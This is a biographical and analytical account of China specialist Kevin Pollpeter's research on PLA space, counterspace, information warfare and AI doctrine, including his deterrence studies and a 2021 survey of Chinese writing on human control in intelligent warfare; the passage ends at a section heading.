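# Kevin Pollpeter: career and research on China's military use of space, information and artificial intelligence

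## Education and early work at RAND, Defense Group Inc. and UC San Diego, to 2015

Kevin Pollpeter is an American analyst who uses Chinese-language sources to study how China's military thinks about space, information warfare and artificial intelligence. In 2024 he became Director of Research at the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), the US Air Force's research centre on China's air, space and missile forces. He was still there in 2025, when the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace policy group, interviewed him on its podcast. But in its first quarterly update of 2026, CASI described its personnel situation as "up in the air".

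Pollpeter took a BA in China Studies at Grinnell College in Iowa and an MA in international policy studies at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, according to his biography at CNA, the nonprofit research organisation that later employed him. He later earned a doctorate from King's College London. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has taken his testimony, describes him as a Chinese linguist by training. By 2008 he had lived in China for two years and his Chinese was advanced. CASI's director called him "a fellow Marine" when welcoming him in 2024. These biographies do not include where he learned Chinese, or when he was in the Marine Corps and what he did there.

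### The PLA and informatized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, and serves the Chinese Communist Party. For decades it prepared for a "People's War", in which it would rely on numbers to defend the Chinese interior. This strategy made less sense once China's most important cities and industries had grown up along the coast. By the early 2000s, PLA strategists were planning for fast, very destructive but limited wars on China's periphery, in which information technology would matter a great deal.

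Informatized warfare (some translators write "informationized") is the PLA's term for war decided by collecting, sharing and denying information over networks. If a satellite spots a ship, the ship's position has to reach a command post, and then a missile unit, before the ship moves too far for the position to be useful. A force that can do this reliably can hit distant targets, but an enemy can make its missiles less effective by jamming the link, breaking into the command post's computers or destroying the satellite. Pollpeter's two early specialities, China's space programme and its information warfare, therefore overlap more than they might seem to.

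Informationized warfare is still a current idea. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a CASI primer that lists it as one of the purposes of the PLA's latest restructuring. However, Chinese writers have now added a further stage, AI-based intelligent warfare.

### Reading Chinese military texts

Pollpeter has based his whole career on reading what Chinese officers and defence scholars publish in newspapers, journals and textbooks. *Entering the Dragon's Lair* (2007), which he wrote at RAND with Roger Cliff, Mark Burles, Michael Chase and Derek Eaton, contains the best early description of how to use this method and how it can go wrong.

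Researchers studying the PLA once had too few Chinese sources, but by the time of the RAND study they had almost too many, and the difficulty was in sorting them. Chinese publications no longer needed official approval, and a new group of civilian and military authors wanted to make their names as pundits. An article by a Chinese officer might therefore set out PLA doctrine or only the officer's own opinion, and an analyst who couldn't tell which could mistake personal opinion for Chinese policy.

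Cliff, Pollpeter and their co-authors judged a text by whether it reflected the PLA's authoritative view or only its author's, and by whether it was written for professionals or the general public. Books from the presses of the PLA's National Defense University and its Academy of Military Sciences did best on both counts, while newsstand magazines for military enthusiasts did badly.

The authors acknowledged that even a text that passes both tests has limits. Doctrinal books are theory, and the PLA may act differently in practice. The authors could not obtain every book they wanted. None of the texts they read was an operational plan against the United States, and it was often unclear whether a passage referred to American forces or Taiwan's. Doctrine also lags behind events, and the texts did not discuss the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq, which were then only a few years old.

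Chinese writings did not establish what China intended to do, so they reasoned that if the United States has a vulnerability, and China has both the means to exploit it and a stated interest in doing so, it would be imprudent to assume that China won't. They extended this to tactics that Chinese writers had discussed only in connection with Taiwan, and to some that China could not yet use against American forces. I think this is reasonable for an air force deciding whether to harden its runways, where ignoring a real threat would do far more harm than preparing for an imaginary one. It is much weaker as a forecast of what Beijing would order.

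### RAND, by 2001 to about 2007

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation. Its Project AIR FORCE division, which produced these studies, is the US Air Force's federally funded centre for policy analysis. Pollpeter's biographies give no dates for his time at RAND or for his next two posts, so these have to be estimated from his publications. In 2001 he and seven others wrote a RAND report on American strategy in Asia. In 2004 he published his own study of contacts between the American and Chinese militaries. He also co-wrote *Dangerous Thresholds*, on managing escalation. He had left RAND by March 2008.

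The study that drew the most notice was *Entering the Dragon's Lair*, sponsored by Air Force headquarters and the commander of Pacific Air Forces. It dealt with a worry that had been growing in Washington since the 1990s, that an enemy who could not beat American forces in open battle might try to stop them from reaching the battlefield. Pentagon planners called this "antiaccess". Most earlier work had assumed that the enemy would use its weapons as an American analyst would in its place, and nobody had looked in depth at what Chinese strategists themselves were considering.

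The authors defined an antiaccess measure as any action that slows the deployment of forces into a theatre, keeps them out of certain places there, or makes them operate from farther away than they would like. This includes bombing an airfield but not short-range air defence, which makes an attack riskier without keeping the attacker out of the region.

They found that Chinese doctrine contained a great deal of advice on how a weaker military can beat a stronger one. Much of that advice would have the same result as an antiaccess strategy, although the doctrine did not treat antiaccess as a strategy and did not seem to have a word for it. PLA writers wanted to avoid a head-on battle, seize the initiative at the start and hit a few key points. They stressed "gaining mastery by striking first", which raised the possibility that China would attack American forces while they were still arriving,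 even if Washington had sent them only as a deterrent.

PLA analysts saw American dependence on information systems as the most tempting target. They distinguished "soft-kill" methods, such as jamming and computer network attack, from "hard-kill" methods, such as explosives and directed-energy weapons, and the possible targets included satellites. They also wrote about striking supply depots, ports and air bases, and called attacks on ports and air bases the most efficient way to gain superiority at sea or in the air. Against aircraft carriers, they discussed overwhelming the ship's defences with massed cruise missiles and possibly using ballistic missiles. The important suggestion that China might threaten Japan to keep American forces off Japanese bases came mainly from interviews with Chinese officers rather than from the texts.

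To judge what all this could do, the authors studied Chinese capabilities and the locations of American bases, consulted specialists, and held a day-long seminar where RAND experts and serving US military personnel worked through a hypothetical war. They concluded that the United States could lose, in the sense that China might achieve its aims while American forces were still largely intact, or that intervening might bring greater losses than Washington would accept.

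They also worried that Chinese leaders might convince themselves that the measures would work, whether or not they would, and so start a war that would not otherwise have happened. The authors therefore wanted the United States to publicise its countermeasures, including stronger shelters at air bases, runway repair teams, a wider choice of airfields and better missile defence, because these could deter China only if its leaders knew about them.

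Andrew Erickson (2009) reviewed the study for the *Naval War College Review*. He noted that it had already attracted widespread attention from policymakers and the media, and he urged American planners to treat antiaccess as a global problem.

### Defense Group Inc., by 2008

Pollpeter next worked at Defense Group Inc., a private contractor that did research for the US government, where space became his main subject. He was China Program Manager at the firm's Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis and deputy director of its East Asia Program.

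In his longest work of the period, *Building for the Future*, Pollpeter (2008) reviewed what China had done in space under its Tenth Five-Year Plan (2001–2005) and asked how the United States should respond. The work began as a paper for a 2005 conference and was later published by the US Army War College.

China's space program had progressed quickly. Beijing budgeted more than 5 billion yuan (about $604 million) for civil space research and development, up from 1.7 billion under the previous plan. Excluding test flights, China put 28 satellites and spacecraft into orbit on 26 rockets without a failure. Launches rose from one in 2001 to eight in 2004, seven of them within four months. Launch preparation time fell from 45 days to 23. In October 2003 China sent its first astronaut into orbit.

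The programme looked modest, though, compared with those of the other space powers. Russia made 117 launches in the same five years and the United States made 90. Only Europe's total, 32, was close to China's. China's sharpest civil imaging satellite had a resolution of about three metres, when an American company was already selling one-metre images. Its Beidou navigation satellites covered only the region around China and were accurate to about 20 metres, while the American GPS covered the globe and was accurate to within several metres.

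Pollpeter made one exception for human spaceflight, where he held that China was ahead of the United States in technology because it had built a capsule and NASA was planning to return to capsules after the space shuttle. This is the least convincing judgement in the monograph, because the argument is about which design was wiser, and China had by then made two crewed flights, one of less than a day and one of five days.

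The military side of the programme was harder to see, because the same hardware often served both civilian and military purposes. His clearest example is the Pioneer, a small rocket that China advertised as a launcher for commercial satellites. Its first version derived from a military missile, the DF-21, and analysts believed China had used it to destroy a satellite in orbit on 11 January 2007. This was a test of a counterspace weapon, which is anything used to disrupt or destroy an opponent's satellites or the links and ground stations they need.

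For Pollpeter, China's rise in space was on balance bad for the United States. It could help the PLA in a war over Taiwan, and it could win China customers and diplomatic influence at American expense. He went through four possible responses:

- Containment was the least workable, and would become less so as China's ties with the rest of the world grew.
- A declared space race might do nothing for relations with Beijing, and the American public might not want to pay for it.
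- Cooperation could build trust, but it could also strengthen a country whose interests often ran against American ones.
- Doing nothing gave away no technology, and also gave up whatever cooperation might bring.

He favoured limited cooperation that would transfer no expertise, such as coordinating scientific research and agreeing on a code of conduct for rescuing astronauts. He thought the United States should respond mainly by managing its own programmes better, retaining its workforce, and better preparing its military for threats from space.

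*Building for the Future* also allows a rough check on how reliable China's published plans were. They were a fair guide to what China would do but slightly optimistic about timing. Pollpeter reported that China planned to land a rover on the Moon in 2012 and bring back lunar soil by 2020. The rover landed in December 2013, and the soil came back in December 2020.

In the same years he wrote short articles for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington. The early ones covered the 2007 anti-satellite test, Beidou and the differences between American and Chinese space policy. In 2011 he described the launch of Tiangong-1, a small orbital laboratory, as the start of a new phase in which China was working towards a long-term human presence in space. China has kept a crew permanently in orbit since 2022. He described the white paper that Beijing issued in December 2011 as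 part of a continuing effort to make the space programme more open and to advertise its progress, though in his title he qualified the increase in transparency with "to a degree".

He also continued to write about the PLA's use of information. A 2010 book chapter covered its command and information networks, which informatized warfare requires.

### UC San Diego, to 2015

Pollpeter then moved to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, in San Diego. The US-China Commission lists him there as deputy director of the Study of Innovation and Technology in China, a project on how the country develops new technology. "Chinese Writings on Cyberwarfare and Coercion", which CNA counts among his main publications, appeared as a chapter in the book *China and Cybersecurity*. The RAND study had treated computer attack mostly as a way to delay or blind American forces.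 Coercion uses the same tools to make an opponent give way, which it may do even if its forces are undamaged.

Pollpeter's main work at San Diego was *China Dream, Space Dream*, a report for the Commission written with Eric Anderson, Jordan Wilson and Fan Yang. The Commission released it on 2 March 2015, with the usual notice that it did not necessarily endorse the conclusions. The report describes China's goal as equality with the United States as a space power, and examines what the space programme contributes to the country's security, economy and diplomacy.

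The military benefits were the most concrete. Satellites help the PLA strike at long range, guide its munitions and connect services that must fight together. The economic and diplomatic benefits were still limited. China had come late to space and relied on American and Russian advances, which kept its technology consistently behind that of the United States. Pollpeter and his co-authors called China a "partial space power" because it had a large programme and a global role but could not yet turn them into enough influence over what other countries did.

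This criticism differs from the one in 2008, when Pollpeter mostly measured the gap between Chinese and American hardware. The 2015 report dealt with how useful the hardware was, and a country can catch up in hardware without catching up in what it can do with it. The conclusion about the effect on the United States had hardly changed. Pollpeter and his co-authors wrote of "negative-sum consequences" for American economic and military security, nearly the phrase he had used seven years earlier. In game theory, a negative-sum contest is one in which the players' combined losses exceed their combined gains. Pollpeter seems to mean simply that the United States ends up worse off.

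The authors expected that the programme, if it continued on its existing course, would eventually give the PLA adequate support in a modern war, compete commercially and bring China political gains. This forecast is hard to disprove because it has no date. The report was still being cited in December 2025, when the House Science Committee, preparing a hearing on China's rise in space, used it as a source on the "Space Dream" that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had set beside his broader "Chinese Dream" of national revival.

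## Space research at CNA and the Air Force's China institute, 2016 to 2026

Pollpeter left San Diego for CNA in 2015 or 2016. CNA gives no starting date, but it was describing him as one of its analysts by 15 December 2016. A book on Chinese naval shipbuilding published that day included his chapter on how China develops and buys warships. He began as a research scientist in the China Studies Division, which later became the China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs Division, and rose to senior research scientist.

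CNA, in Arlington, Virginia, runs the Center for Naval Analyses, which the federal government funds to do research for the Navy and Marine Corps. Pollpeter's division at CNA writes about Asian security for clients it calls "sponsors". The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), part of the Air Force's Air University, published several of his studies while he was still at CNA. His main readers were therefore American officers and officials, and the U.S. government probably paid for much of his research.

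During these years he also earned his doctorate in defence studies at King's College London. He had enrolled by early 2017 and was apparently still a student in late 2020, since his King's profile mentions a report he published that September. By April 2023 the US-China Commission was introducing him as Dr Pollpeter.

In his thesis, *Pride, Power, and Prestige*, Pollpeter argues that China decided to send people into space partly for national security, and partly because human spaceflight serves as a stand-in for economic and military strength and a mark of being a world power. His 2008 monograph had compared Chinese and American spacecraft without explaining why China wanted astronauts. Military usefulness can't explain the expense, since an astronaut does little to help the PLA find a ship. Prestige can explain it, but is hard to test as a motive because almost any visible success would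 fit.

### Space in the PLA's reforms, 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Pollpeter published "Space, the New Domain: Space Operations and Chinese Military Reforms" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The title refers to two developments in the PLA, which had begun to treat space as a place where wars are fought, like land or sea, and was reorganising itself at the same time.

Pollpeter testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 23 February 2017, on a panel covering counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons. According to the hearing record, *China's Advanced Weapons* (2017), he opened by saying that he would speak on China's space and counterspace programmes. CNA also listed AI among his specialities, but Elsa Kania, then an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, covered that subject at the hearing.

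Pollpeter first studied doctrine. A 2015 Chinese defence white paper had officially named space a military domain for the first time. It had also changed the kind of war the PLA should prepare for, from "local wars under informatized conditions" to "informatized local wars". The new phrase put more weight on joint operations and on the networks that connect units of different services. PLA writers describe such a war as a contest between systems, in which damage to one part, such as a satellite, weakens the whole.

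He then described China's work on what American officers call an operationally responsive space force, one that can launch satellites quickly and replace any it loses. Two new rockets used solid fuel, so crews did not have to fuel them before launch and could drive them to sites away from China's four launch centres. One, the Kuaizhou, could reportedly put 300 kilograms into orbit after four hours of preparation, whereas a launch in 2005 had taken weeks to prepare.

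The evidence on weapons was less clear. In 2013 China launched a rocket on what it called a high-altitude science mission, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it rose more than 10,000 kilometres. The US government concluded that it had reached 30,000 kilometres, nearly as high as geosynchronous orbit, where many communications satellites operate. In 2010 one Chinese satellite had bumped into another and changed its orbit. By 2019 Pollpeter thought this might have been docking practice for a space station.

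The third change was the PLA's creation of the Strategic Support Force in December 2015 to run its space and cyber units. PLA sources were clear that the new force would operate the satellites, but they did not mention who would command the weapons for attacking other countries' satellites. Pollpeter nevertheless concluded that the PLA had moved beyond developing technology and was laying the groundwork for using it. The doctrine, the rockets and the reorganisation all support his conclusion, but not knowing who commanded the weapons left an important gap, which he still hadn't filled two years later. The PLA dissolved the force in 2024.

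### Coercion and deterrence: the 2019 testimony

The Commission's next hearing on space, "China in Space: A Strategic Competition?", was on 25 April 2019. In his statement for it, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Pollpeter (2019) asked how China might use space to coerce other countries and whether the United States could deter China from attacking American satellites. The statement is the best single account of his thinking about war in space, and most of his later work develops it.

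Pollpeter began with the Chinese term *weishe*, which is usually translated as "deterrence". English-speaking strategists distinguish deterrence, which is preventing an opponent from acting, from compellence, which is forcing an opponent to act, but *weishe* covers both. An American who reads that the PLA wants stronger space "deterrence" may think only of defense, when the Chinese author also means threats. Pollpeter preferred "coercion", though he said the right word depends on the context.

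One PLA textbook, the *Study of Space Operations*, sets out four steps of increasing intensity. China would first reveal its space forces, for example by testing a weapon. If that failed, it would hold exercises, such as a rehearsal of missile defence. As the crisis worsened, it would launch more satellites or move existing ones. The last step would be a punitive strike, either physical or less destructive, such as jamming. Chinese authors think a physical strike has more psychological effect, but the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, advises caution because it might lead to uncontrollable escalation.

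On the second question, Pollpeter gave it as his own opinion that America's ability to deter China was limited. He had five reasons:

- The Chinese Communist Party probably thinks that it must win any armed conflict to keep its legitimacy at home, so it may accept greater risks.
- PLA analysts regard satellites as the American military's Achilles' heel. They estimate that it gets 70 to 90 percent of its intelligence and 80 percent of its communications through space.
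- Chinese doctrine favours striking first. The textbook's authors want China to avoid firing the first shot "at the strategic level", but to attack first at the campaign and tactical levels.
- China's leaders may get poor advice. The analysts he read seldom discussed the debris that a physical strike creates. They did not discuss China's own growing dependence on satellites, or what might happen if China hit a satellite that warns the United States of nuclear attack. They assumed that an opponent would back down when China escalated.
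- Many Chinese people believe that their country fights only in self-defence, which could make it hard for the Party to retreat.

The third reason is the best supported, because it rests on what PLA authors recommend. The fourth is more alarming but much weaker, because it relies on the lack of discussion in available writings. Officers may well discuss the danger of hitting a warning satellite in documents that no foreigner can read. The estimates of American dependence are also weaker evidence about 2019 than they appear, since the one for communications comes from a Chinese book published in 2002. They still help show what Chinese officers have been taught.

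Pollpeter wrote that after decades of study, specialists still had an "inadequate grasp" of how China's leaders make decisions, and that PLA thinking on escalation might still be changing. He therefore argued that if the United States can't be confident of deterring an attack, it should make an attack less worthwhile by spreading its work over more satellites, hardening them, developing defensive and offensive weapons of its own, and depending less on space.

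### The Chinese public story, and the limits of export controls

*China's Space Narrative* examines how Chinese sources portray China's space relationship with the United States. Pollpeter wrote it with Timothy Ditter, Anthony Miller and Brian Waidelich. It came out on 17 September 2020 as a joint project of CASI and CNA, according to SpaceNews.

*China's Space Narrative*, by Pollpeter, Ditter and colleagues, draws on publicly available Chinese-language material. The Chinese sources call the United States the leading space power but expect China to overtake it by the middle of the century. CASI's summary describes the space programme as part of the Party's goal of making China "rich, strong, and proud", which is close to the argument of Pollpeter's thesis. The sources present China as a modernising country committed to peace, science and cooperation. They also play down the military side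 of the programme, according to a passage of the study quoted in Law in Action's *Government Intervention is Great*.

The PLA's textbooks give a very different picture, repeating that "whoever controls space will control the Earth". The two do not strictly contradict each other, because a country can want both peaceful cooperation and the ability to win a war. A reader needs both, since the public material badly understates the PLA's interest in space and the textbooks don't show how much China gains from its reputation as a partner. SpaceNews reported that the study treated China's soft power and diplomacy as a possible threat to the American position.

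Pollpeter appeared again before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 13 April 2023, at its *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). The Commission counted three earlier appearances, so this was at least his fourth. The subject this time was whether export controls work. In 1999 Congress had barred China from launching satellites with American components, and in 2011 it had ended most contact between NASA and China. Yet Pollpeter (2023), in *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities*, judged that China had become a world leader in space and missile technology. He attributed this partly to Russian help and partly to long-term planning, ample money, better programme management and a younger, better-educated workforce.

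China's satellite fleet grew quickly, from 284 working satellites in November 2018 to more than 500 by the time of this hearing. China had completed its global navigation system in 2020, as planned. It was also fielding missiles that far outranged the Harpoon, America's most common anti-ship missile. The Harpoon reaches 130 kilometres, and the DF-26 could hit targets more than 3,000 kilometres away.

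Pollpeter thought this history showed the limits of "decoupling", the policy of cutting technological ties with China. That conclusion holds if the controls were meant to stop China's progress. But they may still have slowed it, since Pollpeter called foreign assistance "instrumental" to that progress.

The 2023 statement gives the range of China's YJ-18 anti-ship missile as 537 nautical miles. This is almost certainly a slip for kilometres, since the Pentagon's figure is 290 nautical miles, or 537 kilometres. The statement also describes the PLA as "expected to deploy" an anti-satellite laser by 2020, though that date had passed more than two years earlier. The forecast came from a 2019 speech by the acting Secretary of Defense, which Pollpeter had quoted at the earlier hearing, and readers in 2023 needed to know whether it had come true.

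### *Coercive Space Activities* and the move to CASI

In February 2024 CASI published *Coercive Space Activities*, in which Pollpeter developed the ideas in the 2019 testimony. He examined how PLA authors think about deterrence and compellence in space, and whether their ideas help explain China's actions there. According to The Washington Times (2024), he found that Chinese planners think space weapons are easier to use than nuclear ones and could put more effective pressure on the United States. A threat to disable a satellite is more credible than a nuclear threat because disabling a satellite kills nobody, while carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal.

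This doctrine offers another way to interpret the 2007 anti-satellite test and a 2022 operation in which China's Shijian-21 spacecraft towed a satellite into a "graveyard" orbit, out of the way of working ones. The summary of the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Coercive Space Activities* suggests that such acts may be meant as displays of capability and resolve, which could also raise doubts about America's nuclear deterrent. The summary is right to be tentative, because a country that only wanted to clear away a dead satellite would tow it in the same way. The doctrine shows that the PLA has a use for such displays, but not that any particular act was one.

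Pollpeter joined the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), which the Department of the Air Force runs and funds, between April and early July 2024. CASI announced his appointment in its update for that quarter, noting that he had already written several reports for it. In the same quarter, CASI briefed Pentagon planners, the director of space policy at the National Security Council and several Space Force units, and played the opponent in an Air Force wargame. It also publishes on many subjects other than space, including coastal missiles and aviation fuel.

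### The 2025 deterrence scorecard

On 19 May 2025 CASI published *Deterring China's Use of Force in the Space Domain*, by Pollpeter and two CNA researchers, Elizabeth Barrett and April Herlevi. CNA prepared the study and lists it among its publications, though Pollpeter had left CNA almost a year before. The Washington Times (2025) called all three CNA specialists, while the Mitchell Institute correctly listed Pollpeter under CASI and the other two under CNA.

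In 2019 Pollpeter had offered five reasons for doubt as a personal opinion. Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi (2025) examined the same question more systematically. They started from the Cold War, when the threat of nuclear retaliation helped to keep the peace, and asked whether anything similar could protect satellites. They drew up a "deterrence scorecard" of ten factors that affect how well the United States can deter China in space, and judged only two of them favourable.

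The fullest public list of the factors is in a critical article, China in Space's *China's Space Investments Avoids Conflict, USAF Study Finds*. Here they are, with the likely bearing of each on deterrence:

- **Military balance.** A stronger opponent is harder to frighten, and China's forces have been growing quickly.
- **Offensive doctrine.** An army that expects to win by striking first has a reason not to wait.
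- **Ambiguous intentions.** If nobody can tell a test from preparations for an attack, it is hard to know when to issue a warning.
- **Uncrewed systems.** Destroying a machine costs no lives, so leaders may think they can do it without starting a larger war.
- **Dissatisfaction with the status quo.** A country that dislikes the existing order has less to lose by upsetting it.
- **Asymmetries in space capability.** The side that needs its satellites more has more to fear from an exchange of attacks.
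- **China's growing dependence on space.** The more China uses satellites, the more it would lose in such an exchange.
- **Space as a warfighting domain.** Once armed forces treat space as a battlefield, satellites look like ordinary targets.
- **Weak international norms.** Few agreed rules forbid attacks on satellites, so breaking them costs little.
- **Reassurances and inducements.** Deterrence works better if the other side believes that restraint will bring it something.

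China's growing dependence on space is evidently one of the two favourable factors, since every satellite Beijing launches gives it more reason to avoid a fight in orbit. Pollpeter complained in 2019 that Chinese analysts ignored their own vulnerability. The growing dependence partly addresses that complaint, because the vulnerability exists whether or not anyone writes about it, though it can restrain only leaders who know about it.

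Doctrine is one of the factors rated unfavourable. PLA doctrine calls for taking the initiative at the start of a war, and the officers who apply it believe that American forces can hardly fight without satellites. If a war over Taiwan looked likely, attacking those satellites would therefore promise a large gain, especially on the first day, before the United States had moved or protected any of them. To deter the attack, Washington would have to make Chinese leaders believe that it would inflict a greater loss in response. The paper concluded that China's emphasis on the offensive, together with American dependence on space, "may make U.S. space assets irresistible targets". It added that the PLA's goal of being able to take Taiwan by force by 2027 made the problem worse.

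If the United States spreads its work over hundreds of satellites, China will gain much less from a first strike, even if neither country changes its doctrine. The paper's main recommendation is therefore that American planners should aim first to deny China the advantage of a first strike, and treat deterrence as a secondary objective. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted this recommendation at length in *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space*. The paper held that the United States and its allies might still deter the most dangerous attacks, such as those that kill people or fill an orbit with debris. Jamming a signal for an hour is much harder to deter, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a war over it.

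The score of two out of ten is rough, because several factors overlap and they don't all matter equally. Offensive doctrine and the treatment of space as a battlefield both come largely from the same military writings, and the military balance includes some of the asymmetries in space. If dependence on satellites became great enough, it might outweigh most of the other factors.

### The charge of threat inflation

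China in Space, a website that follows the Chinese space programme, called the study an example of "threat inflation". Its article argues that the study expresses American worries about losing dominance, when China is only modernising and seeking parity. It also argues that critics treat China's dual-use satellites as proof of military intent, even though almost all space technology has military uses and the United States makes heavy use of commercial systems such as SpaceX's Starlink. The article adds that China has repeatedly opposed putting weapons in space, and quotes Fu Cong, China's representative at the United Nations, who said in 2024 that space "is not an arena for countries to fight each other".

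The point about dual-use technology is sound, since a satellite that photographs crops can also photograph an airfield. Owning one does not prove what a government plans to do. Pollpeter had acknowledged in 2019 that most space technology is dual-use, though he added that China also has an explicit policy of combining civilian and military work. The same caution about inferring plans from technology should apply to his reading of the Shijian-21.

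The other two points are weaker. Opposing weapons placed in space does not rule out firing a missile from the ground, as China did in 2007. The article also does not rebut the PLA textbooks in which officers recommend attacking first in space. These textbooks are much better evidence of military thinking than a diplomat's speech.

The study includes much that an exaggerated account would have left out. It counts China's dependence on satellites as a reason for restraint. The article's headline overstates that finding by presenting one favourable factor as the study's overall conclusion, although eight of the ten factors were not favourable. The study also casts doubt on the ability of "any country" to protect its satellites by deterrence, which applies to China as much as to the United States. The scorecard measures how well Washington could discourage an attack, not how likely Beijing is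 to order one, so a poor score does not mean that China wants to fight.

A better criticism is that the paper lists the treatment of space as a warfighting domain among its ten factors, yet recommends that the United States develop space as one. Dispersing satellites threatens nobody, but the offensive weapons that Pollpeter had recommended in 2019, alongside hardening and dispersal, would give the PLA its own reason to fear a first strike, and perhaps to strike first.

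## The 2021 study of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence in war

On 18 October 2017 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Communist Party's 19th congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", a term that covers any military use of AI, from logistics to combat. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Xi also called on the PLA in that speech to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. The PLA was therefore supposed to speed up its work on AI while it was still learning to fight with networks.

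Four years later, Pollpeter and a CNA colleague, Amanda Kerrigan, published *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study of how Chinese writers had interpreted this instruction. They called it "a preliminary analysis". It seems to be Pollpeter's first substantial publication on AI. CNA's early 2017 profile of him named AI among his specialities but listed no publications on it.

### The 52 articles

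Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" in articles published from the day of Xi's speech to 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles from six outlets tied to the Party, the government or the PLA, and coded each article by the themes it covered. *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, supplied 69 percent of the sample, and a second PLA newspaper supplied 6 percent. The rest came from *Study Times*, *China Social Science News*, *Science & Technology Daily* and *China Youth Daily*. Writers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest institute for military research, wrote more than a quarter of the articles.

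A newspaper column would have much less authority than a doctrinal textbook under the test that Pollpeter and his RAND co-authors used in 2007. But newspapers can show an ongoing debate, which textbooks seldom do.

### What intelligent warfare means

Few of the writers defined intelligent warfare. One definition describes it as using AI throughout the military to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". The word "replace" is important because AI takes over some of the jobs that computers only help people do in informatized warfare.

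Chinese writers present intelligent warfare as the third stage of warfare. For much of the twentieth century, machines replaced muscle in mechanized warfare, and armies cared most about the range and destructive power of their weapons. From the 1990s, informatized warfare connected those weapons through networks. A network might carry a satellite's picture of a ship to an officer, who identifies the ship and chooses a missile. In intelligent warfare, software might do both jobs and perhaps order the launch.

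The writers disagreed about how sharp the break between the stages would be. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, surveyed much of the same debate for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. Some writers in that survey expected a military revolution, while others expected only the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida suggested that they disagreed because they had made different guesses about how fast AI would improve.

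Of the 52 articles, 31 discussed at least one of the three things that writers considered the foundations of intelligent warfare:

- **Data.** Software that recognises ships must first learn from many pictures of ships. Writers called data the "new oil", and authors from the Academy of Military Sciences wanted the PLA to centralise its databases and adopt common formats.
- **Algorithms.** These are the procedures that turn data into a prediction or a decision. Some writers expected war to become a contest between algorithms, in which the side with the better ones would read the battlefield faster and more accurately.
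- **Computing power.** Writers thought it essential for processing large amounts of data in real time, and several put their hopes in quantum, optical and biological computers.

The writers agreed that uncrewed systems would do more of the fighting. They discussed swarms most often, in which thousands of cheap drones could attack together, exhaust an expensive air defence system, and keep working after losing some drones. Other writers thought instead that AI would make each unit so effective that a commander would need fewer units. Many also expected machines to extend the fighting to places where people can hardly operate, such as the deep sea, where a weapon could wait near a chokepoint until it was needed.

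### The dispute over human control

Human-machine teaming appeared in 34 of the 52 articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan reported that most writers expected people to stay in charge, especially of strategy. These writers made three main arguments: that people will still have to invent, design, build and manage the machines; that war is a conflict between people, so winning it means influencing people; and that machines lack human creativity and flexibility.

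Only the argument about creativity gives much reason to keep a commander involved once fighting starts. A person can design a weapon without deciding when it fires, and a machine can frighten an enemy population without supervision. But the argument about creativity could weaken every year as technology improves.

Some writers relied on ideology instead. Mao taught that people, more than weapons, decide wars, and these writers repeated that humans would always be the "decisive factor". One cited the PLA's history of beating stronger enemies with flexible tactics and argued that no machine could imitate those tactics. Another listed "indestructible political beliefs" among the strengths that let a weaker army win. It is hard to know how much weight to give such passages, because an officer writing in the Party's press has good reason to affirm Mao's teaching, whether or not it would affect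 the officer's choice of weapons.

A minority of writers expected machines to take over because they are faster. These writers often used the OODA loop, the American strategist John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argued that if AI can complete the cycle in milliseconds, a commander who insists on approving every step will lose to one who does not. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University cited the 2016 match in which Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and expected neural networks eventually to take people "out of the loop". An article in *PLA Daily* on 11 February 2020 also described a smaller role for people. It contrasted informatized war, with the "human in the loop", with intelligent war, which has "data in the loop" and leaves people to help the machines process intelligence.

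The two camps overlapped. In their footnotes, Pollpeter and Kerrigan directly cite five articles for the view that machines will displace people, and they cite four of the five elsewhere for the view that humans remain essential. Li Minghai's article is one of the four, and Iida's fuller summary of it explains how it can support both views. Li expected people to make the decisions that need artistry while machines did the calculating, and he expected fully automatic decisions only after further advances in neural networks. At least some of the dispute is therefore about when machines will be good enough, so a writer can support human command today and still expect it to end.

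Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that the writers also disagreed about what human control would involve. Some wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally, and one of these called total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have people choose the targets and assign the missions, after which weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. In another article, people would influence the weapons only through software, data and the goals they set, which would still count as human control even if a programmer had finished work years before an attack.

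The clearest proposal comes from Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, whom Iida discusses at length. They divided command by level:

| Level of command | What AI would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical, such as missile defence | Take command where human reactions are too slow | Direct command in politically sensitive or complicated cases |
| Campaign, such as planning operations and allocating resources | Take over part of the authority | The rest of it |
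| Strategic | Assist only | When to start and stop fighting, and weapons that could kill on a large scale |

This is close to the majority position that Pollpeter and Kerrigan described. That position would allow a machine to decide to fire at the tactical level while a human remained in command of the war.

### Cognitive warfare, first strikes and the chance of war

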